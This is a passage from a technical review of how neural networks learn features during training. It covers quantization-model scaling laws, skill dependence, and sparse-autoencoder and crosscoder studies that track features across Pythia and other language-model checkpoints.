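This reversal happens only when the starting weights are of intermediate size. If they are larger, the strongest feature leads throughout training, and if they are very small, every feature shrinks to zero and the network learns nothing. If the loss reaches zero and the direction of the weights settles, that direction is the same as for gradient descent, so analyzing only the end of training would not reveal the reversal.

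Moon and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with several examples and deeper diagonal networks. A convolutional network trained on MNIST emphasized faint background pixels more with SAM than with gradient descent. This agrees with the theory, but only qualitatively.

### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

If features appear suddenly, the loss of a large model might be expected to fall in visible steps. Instead it usually follows a smooth power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that the model learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of examples that need the kth most common skill is

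pₖ ∝ k^(−(1+γ))

with γ above zero. In the simplest version, each example needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the example by a fixed amount. After the model has learned n skills, its loss above the lowest possible value is proportional to the share of examples that need one of the others:

p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + … ∝ n^(−γ)

If a skill takes a time proportional to 1/pₖ to learn, the model reaches skill n at a time proportional to n^(1+γ). The number of skills it has learned by time t is therefore proportional to t^(1/(1+γ)), which gives

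loss above the minimum ∝ t^(−γ/(1+γ))

For γ = 1, a hundred times more training cuts this loss about tenfold. The table assumes that the first skill takes 100 steps.

| Steps | Skills learned | Examples that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.6% |

The second skill lowers the remaining loss by more than a third, the eleventh by 9%, and the 101st by 1%. The later drops are too small to see in the total loss.

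The same reasoning gives laws for model size and dataset size. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls as (number of weights)^(−γ). If the model trains repeatedly on the same dataset and needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for dataset size is γ/(1+γ), the same as for time.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 parity tasks, each with three relevant bits out of 100 and a separate input bit that indicated the task. Task frequencies followed a power law with γ = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly along an approximate power law.

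The total loss can follow the same power law whether skills are learned suddenly or gradually. If the error on each skill faded gradually, as e^(−pₖt), which could happen with fixed features, the sum of pₖ·e^(−pₖt) would still fall with the same exponent, −γ/(1+γ). The same is true of any reasonable learning curve that depends only on pₖt. The exponent depends on how common the skills are and how learning time varies with frequency, so researchers have to look at skills individually to find out whether they appear suddenly.

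### Where the learning times come from

Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/pₖ. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives this relationship from the model described in the section on linear networks, which is a sum of ready-made functions, each multiplied by aₖbₖ. Nam and colleagues also assume that no two functions are active on the same input and that the model has only the N most common ones. The average square of each function is then proportional to pₖ. The product aₖbₖ follows an S-curve whose growth rate is proportional to pₖ, so its learning time is proportional to 1/pₖ. They use this model to derive scaling laws for time, data, parameters and computation.

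Ren and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn their features instead of starting with ready-made functions. Simon and colleagues cite this work for groups of neurons that specialise in different features and for scaling laws that come from power laws in the task.

Skills may also depend on one another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give the example of learning x⁸, which is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. They replace the learning time 1/pₖ with

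(difficulty, given the skills already learned) / (share of examples that need the skill)

In an experiment with 64 equally difficult parity tasks, the network generally learned more common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop for a single task.

They then built tasks from two parts, in which the answer is 0 only if both parts are 1. A network that has learned one part can predict the answer whenever that part is 0 but has to guess otherwise, so its loss should plateau at half a bit, as it did in the task they highlight. The order of learning also depended on frequency. When the combined tasks were only 1.1 times as common as their simpler components, the network learned the components first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the combined tasks first.

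Dependence between skills could also change the scaling exponents. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, the quantisation model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. Their alternative, the Domino model, gives the same exponent for steps as for model size, which they consider closer to published results. The two exponents would match if the number of learned skills grew in proportion to training time. They don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling, since both models predict no improvement with model size when γ = 0.

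### Are the skills of language models discrete?

Michaud and colleagues looked for discrete skills by measuring the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. If each token depended on one skill, its loss should drop at a single model size. They found some tokens like this, but most improved at several sizes, and the losses did not fall into separate groups for learned and unlearned tokens. Most tokens may depend on many skills, or the improvement may be gradual, which they acknowledge could be the simpler explanation. Even the sudden drops could be noise, because each model size had only one training run.

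They also tried to identify skills by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups with similar loss gradients in the smallest model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Across the first six models, loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, so group size should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is a weak test, because even an uncertainty of 0.2 would allow any γ from 0.04 to 0.44. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict scaling exponents from the data and architecture.

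More recent work gives some support for sudden changes beneath a smooth average loss. Minniti and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kangaslahti and colleagues found that the average loss hid breakthroughs on groups of examples during language-model training. They also cite evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Their own theory has not been tested on natural language, and they point out that a breakthrough on a task could reflect several partly learned skills instead of one.

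Gradual improvement can also look sudden if a task has many steps and the model must get them all right. With ten steps, improving accuracy on each from 70% to 90% raises success on the whole task from 3% to 35%, and improving it to 99% raises success to 90%. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues mention earlier work that explained emergent abilities by multiplying success rates in this way.

A sudden drop in loss also doesn't mean that the feature behind it formed suddenly, as the experiments in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) showed.

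## Tracking features through language model training, from 2024

To find out when a feature forms in a language model, researchers have to look for it in the activations at each checkpoint instead of inferring the timing from the loss. Since 2024, they have done this mostly with sparse autoencoders and mostly on Pythia models. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to 143,000.

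### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x for one token of text and computes how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The vector dᵢ, called the decoder vector, is the feature's direction in activation space. Gradient descent adjusts e, d, b and c to minimise the average of

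‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The term with λ penalises the use of features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2·(1, 0) + 1.6·(0, 1) and also 2·(0.6, 0.8). Both versions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ with two features and 2λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the K largest values of f. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is most active.

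Following a feature over time is harder, because autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints number their features differently and find partly different ones. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, used separate autoencoders and compared only the kinds of feature at each checkpoint. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a method called SAE-Track, which starts each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one, so a feature can keep its number. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained one autoencoder on the last checkpoint and applied it to all the earlier ones.

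### Crosscoders and decoder norms

A crosscoder handles all the checkpoints at once. Its encoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into one shared list of values f, but each checkpoint t has its own decoder vectors:

x̂(t) = f₁·d₁(t) + f₂·d₂(t) + … + c(t)

The penalty now multiplies each fᵢ by the norm of dᵢ(t) and sums the products over the checkpoints. If the model has no such feature at checkpoint t, a long dᵢ(t) increases both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks dᵢ(t). Its norm can therefore measure the feature's strength at that checkpoint. The table tracks one invented feature in a layer with two neurons.

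| Step | Decoder vector | Norm | Share of peak norm | Cosine with final direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | (0.10, −0.05) | 0.11 | 12% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.36 | 39% | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | (0.60, 0.70) | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.80 | 87% | 1.00 |

For an input with f = 2, the feature adds (0.6, 0.4) to the activations at step 1,000 and (1.2, 1.4) at step 10,000. In this invented example, the feature's direction is nearly final at step 1,000, while its norm is still well below the peak. Doubling f and halving all four decoder vectors would leave the feature's contribution to the activations unchanged, so only the shape of the norm's curve is meaningful, and researchers usually divide the norm by its peak.

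In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature's norm measures its strength. At each checkpoint of Pythia-160M, they trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether a feature was active. The correlation between a probe's error and the feature's norm averaged −0.87, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to detect. The probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

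### Most features begin to form near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features. Some features were present in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached their peak at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

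The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. To explain this, Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions soon matched both closely, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that a statistical phase precedes a feature-learning phase.

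They also measured how much room each feature has in activation space. A feature scores 1 if it is perpendicular to all the others, and two equally strong features that share a direction score ½ each. The total score fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. They infer that the features from initialisation get compressed to make room for new ones.

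The order fits Belrose and colleagues' finding that language models learn the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. But the evidence for a phase without feature learning is weaker. A model can predict the next token from the current one using mainly its input and output matrices, which a crosscoder on the middle layer doesn't cover, so features could be changing in those matrices. Ge and colleagues also compare their phases to the fitting and compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but the comparison is loose because Ge and colleagues' measure of room contracts first and expands later.

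### Single words before concepts

Features for more complex patterns tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31, so rated complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak times. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

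Xu and colleagues measured formation without using norms. For each feature, they found the 25 inputs that activated it most at the end of training. They then calculated, for every checkpoint,

progress = (average similarity of the activations for these inputs) − (average similarity for random inputs)

In Pythia-410M, features for a single token, such as "century", scored high from the start, while features for a concept, such as user authentication, started low and rose gradually. The results were similar in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of GPT-2. Token features can exist before training because even a transformer with random weights carries each token's identity through its layers, so the same token produces similar activations in different texts.

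The measure rises gradually, but the parts of a concept may each be learned abruptly. The measure averages over 25 inputs, so it would rise smoothly even if each input joined the group abruptly at a different time.

One example shows a feature becoming more selective. Before training, a feature for the token "firm" was active both when the word meant a company and when it meant solid, as in "a firm threat". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies.

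Inaba and colleagues studied llm-jp-3-1.8B, a bilingual model trained mostly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate autoencoder with 32,768 features on the model's middle layer at each of six training steps (10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240). They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

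At first, most features were mixed because they were active on apparently random tokens. Features for one language, such as one for the English word "known" at step 10,000, became more common in the middle of training. The share of mixed features rose again later, this time because they had the same meaning in both languages. For example, one feature in the final model was active where English or Japanese text defines a term. Inaba and colleagues also sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand and found that token features increased before concept features. Since they didn't match features between checkpoints, they can't tell whether English and Japanese features merged or new bilingual ones replaced them.

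### Directions that keep moving

A feature's direction can keep changing after its meaning has settled. Xu and colleagues compared each decoder vector with its final direction. The cosine similarity was low early in training, then rose quickly and levelled off, but many features that already had a stable meaning were still changing direction. They found the same pattern when they tracked features backwards from the last autoencoder, so starting from the earliest checkpoint is unlikely to have caused it.

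Ge and colleagues found a sharper turning point. Before step 1,000, most features' directions were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards. The features then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training their directions were still clearly similar to those shortly after step 1,000.

Such movement doesn't necessarily change what a feature does. If all of a layer's activations rotate together and the weights applied to them rotate in the same way, the output stays the same. Comparing a feature's direction during training with its final direction doesn't distinguish this shared rotation from a rotation of that feature alone.

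Drift also makes it risky to look for features with an autoencoder from the end of training, as Sawmya and colleagues did for Pythia-12B. They used 25 checkpoints and about 26,000 exam questions in subjects from physics to law. Their autoencoder had 512 features, only one of which could be active per question. They kept the features whose automatically generated labels passed a test.

Fewer than 3% of these features were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were by the end. In between, the share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points in the next 10,000 steps. Features related to physics, mathematics and law appeared early, while those for history, biology and chemistry stayed at zero until about step 10,000.

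These times may be too late. If an early checkpoint already has a feature at full strength, but at 60 degrees to its final direction, an encoder vector pointing in the final direction responds only half as strongly, and another feature could easily take the single active place. The curve may therefore partly show when directions approached their final positions, and the large dip could be a temporary rotation instead of a loss of knowledge. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganisation.

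### Which features the output depends on

A strong feature may have no effect on what the model predicts. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured when features matter for grammar. Their test items have a correct next word and a wrong one, as in a choice between "is" and "are". A feature's indirect effect is the change in

log(probability of the wrong word) − log(probability of the correct word)

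when the feature's activation becomes zero. They estimated this from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn. The relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of the effect there divided by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints in the comparison. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 0 give relative effects of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

The table gives the results for some features of Pythia-1B, at checkpoints that correspond to about steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

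| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Multi-word nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on these tasks rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and then stayed about the same. The features it used continued to change, so a model's method can change while its accuracy stays stable. Ge and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-160M on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where three features each contributed the most at different points in training. On each of their tasks, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the model's performance.

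The relative indirect effect does not show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature that helps by 0.4 at one checkpoint and harms by 0.4 at another scores ½ at each, the same as a feature that helps equally at both.

Bayazit and colleagues also studied OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had a main-verb detector that worked only in English. By 341 billion tokens, more of the features that mattered for subject-verb agreement were shared across several languages, although Arabic and Hindi shared fewer. This result agrees with the bilingual study and adds evidence that the shared features affect the output.

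In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) asked how few components of a layer are enough to preserve the model's predictions. They examined seven language models, each at eight checkpoints and six layers. They split the matrix of activations into components using four standard methods rather than sparse autoencoders. They then learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each component, rebuilt the activations from the weighted components, put the result back into the model and measured the effect on new text.

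| What the chosen components had to preserve | Share of components kept | Loss of accuracy | Error in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73% | 0.4 points | 0.22 |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.8 points | 0.96 |
| The final checkpoint's activations, from earlier components | 29% | 2.7 points | 1.01 |

An error of 1 is what one would get by replacing every activation with the layer's average. The predictions thus survived almost unchanged when the rebuilt activations were nearly as wrong as that. Bernas and colleagues explain that, for small errors, the change in predictions is approximately

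½ × (the output's sensitivity to the error) × (the squared error)

An error of size 2 along a direction with sensitivity 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.02, while an error of 0.5 along a direction with sensitivity 1 adds 0.125. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately may therefore use most of its entries for patterns that hardly affect the output.

The result depends on how demanding the test is. In the last row, the activations were slightly worse than the average activation, yet accuracy fell by less than three points. If the average activation preserved predictions nearly as well, the small number of components would mean little. Bernas and colleagues also found that the pattern over checkpoints and layers differed between models, so their results don't identify a single moment at which concepts become sufficient.

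A model can also hold information that its last matrix can't yet express. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this matrix, the readout, which turns the last hidden state h into a score h·w for each token in the vocabulary. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 prefers "is" to "are". If the readout from the end of training replaces the one from step 1,000 and the hidden state stays the same, the preference switches to "are". A change in a token's score is

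Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

so it can come from the hidden state, the readout or both.

Probes could decode whether the subject was singular or plural before the readout from that checkpoint, or from any intermediate one, gave the right verb. He and colleagues then trained three small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout developed earlier and closed the gap between encoding and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the intervention is good evidence that the readout can delay visible progress. It also means that a feature's indirect effect depends on later layers as well as on the feature itself.

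### Collapse, expansion and compression

The shape of all the activations together can be measured without a dictionary. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, did this for OLMo-2 models and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took the last layer's activations for 15,000 texts and calculated the share pᵢ of the variance along each principal direction. The effective rank is

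exp(−p₁·ln p₁ − p₂·ln p₂ − …)

With four directions, it is 4 if the shares are equal, 2.6 if they are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 1.2 if they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

The effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was rising to its maximum. It then grew two- to threefold, and shrank again as variance concentrated in the dominant directions. In the largest OLMo-2 model tracked, further expansion and compression followed. In Pythia, the model's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of phrases in its training data late in the expansion. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the compression.

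Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model that predicts classes from a few internal dimensions. The three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. When either condition was missing, the representation only expanded. When both were met, the weights and activations for common classes aligned during the collapse, then grew during the expansion. The model learned rare classes later, mostly reusing directions that were already strong.

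The timing of the early changes in Pythia can be compared across studies.

| Measurement | Change | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues, grammar tests | Accuracy rises from near chance to above 90% | 64–2,000 |
| He and colleagues, crosscoder on the readout | Readout reorganises | 512–1,600 |
| Ge and colleagues, crosscoder on the middle layer | Most features begin to form | Around 1,000 |
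| Li and colleagues, effective rank | Collapse gives way to expansion | Around 1,430, when the learning rate peaks |
| Sawmya and colleagues, autoencoder from the last checkpoint | Largest rise in active features | 30,000–40,000 |

The measurements agree well, except for the one in the last row, which drift may have delayed. But they are not independent, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order with the same learning rate schedule, and that schedule may partly determine the timing.

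The results also diverge after the expansion. Ge and colleagues describe a contraction and an expansion in the space features occupy, but no later compression. Both results can be right, because effective rank depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. It can fall as a few strong directions take a growing share of the variance, even while new features keep forming along weaker ones.

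Weak directions can also be useful, even when variance is concentrated in the strong ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, accuracy on a science test fell from 84% to 23%. Removing the strongest directions had very little effect.

### What a dictionary can miss

One weakness of dictionary studies is that the features they find depend partly on the random seed. He and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose that showed this for autoencoders trained on the same activations. A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints, but a second crosscoder with a new seed could still divide the same activations differently. Bayazit and colleagues tried three seeds and found that their crosscoders rebuilt the activations about equally well, but this doesn't show that the crosscoders contained the same features. Findings about when most features form are therefore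 more reliable than findings about the history of any one feature.

Finding interpretable features in a model also doesn't prove that the model learned them. Heap and colleagues (2025), whom Ge and colleagues cite, used sparse autoencoders to find such features in transformers that had never been trained. The token features at step 0 in the SAE-Track study are probably of this kind. Studies that include the starting weights can separate these features from those that appear later. The features missing at the start are mainly concept features.

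Weak features may not appear in the dictionary at all. Suppose an input contains a feature with strength s, and the decoder vector has length 1 and points in exactly the right direction. The autoencoder then minimises (s − f)² + λf, and the best value is

f = s − λ/2, or 0 if s is below λ/2

With λ = 0.4, growth from 0.05 to 0.15 is invisible because both values give zero. Growth from 0.25 to 0.5 looks like growth from 0.05 to 0.3, so a doubling appears as a sixfold increase. The penalty Ge and colleagues used levels off for strong features, which reduces the distortion for them but not for weak ones. Features may therefore start to form earlier and less suddenly than a dictionary indicates.

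Crosscoders are also poorly suited to measuring selectivity, which is one of the two parts of sharpening. A crosscoder computes each feature's value f from all the checkpoints together, so a feature that responds broadly at first and narrowly later may split into two features. In the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues, a feature counts as active only if its value times its decoder norm exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a feature needs a value above 1 when its norm is 0.1, but only above 0.1 when its norm is 1. A feature whose norm grows during training can therefore seem to become less selective simply because more inputs pass the threshold.

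### Does direction settle before strength grows?

The existing data are compatible with direction settling before strength, but don't show that it does. The best support comes from Ge and colleagues, who found that features kept much of the direction they had shortly after step 1,000 and often reached peak strength much later. But the large change of direction and the start of growth in strength both fall around step 1,000. Because there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, either could have come first by several hundred steps.

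The directions before step 1,000 are also hard to interpret. An inactive feature in these crosscoders keeps a small decoder norm, so it has a direction even if the model has not learned the feature yet. Part of the apparent turn may be the change from an arbitrary direction to a real one.

SAE-Track shows feature directions moving long after the features have a stable meaning, which is evidence against early, complete alignment. However, it can't compare changes in direction with growth in length, because its decoder vectors always have length 1. He and colleagues' crosscoder records both norms and directions for the readout. But they located the reorganisation with a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together, so the score can't show which change came first.

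A better measurement would need many checkpoints between steps 256 and 2,000, and a feature defined without a dictionary. For example, a researcher could subtract the average activation for singular nouns from the average for plural nouns at each checkpoint. The direction of this difference would be the feature's direction, and its length relative to the overall spread of the activations would measure the feature's strength.

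Noise would still make a weak feature seem to turn. To correct for this, the researcher could split the nouns into two halves and calculate the direction from each. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 at an early checkpoint and 0.98 at the end, a feature that never turned would show a cosine of √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.7 between the checkpoints. Dividing the measured cosine by 0.7 removes this effect, as long as the two checkpoints use different halves.

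The final direction may also be the wrong standard, because the theory predicts alignment with whatever reduces the loss at the time, and this changes as the model learns. At each checkpoint, the researcher should also compare the feature with the direction in which a small change to the activations would lower the loss most.

Even if direction did settle first, this would be weak evidence for the mechanism. A short random vector that moves in a straight line towards a perpendicular vector ten times as long reaches a cosine of 0.9 with it after covering only 17% of the distance, without any exponential growth. A stronger test would take a checkpoint from before the growth, remove the small part of the weights that already points in the feature's later direction, and resume training. If the growth starts from this early alignment, the feature should appear later than it does after removing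 an equally large random part.
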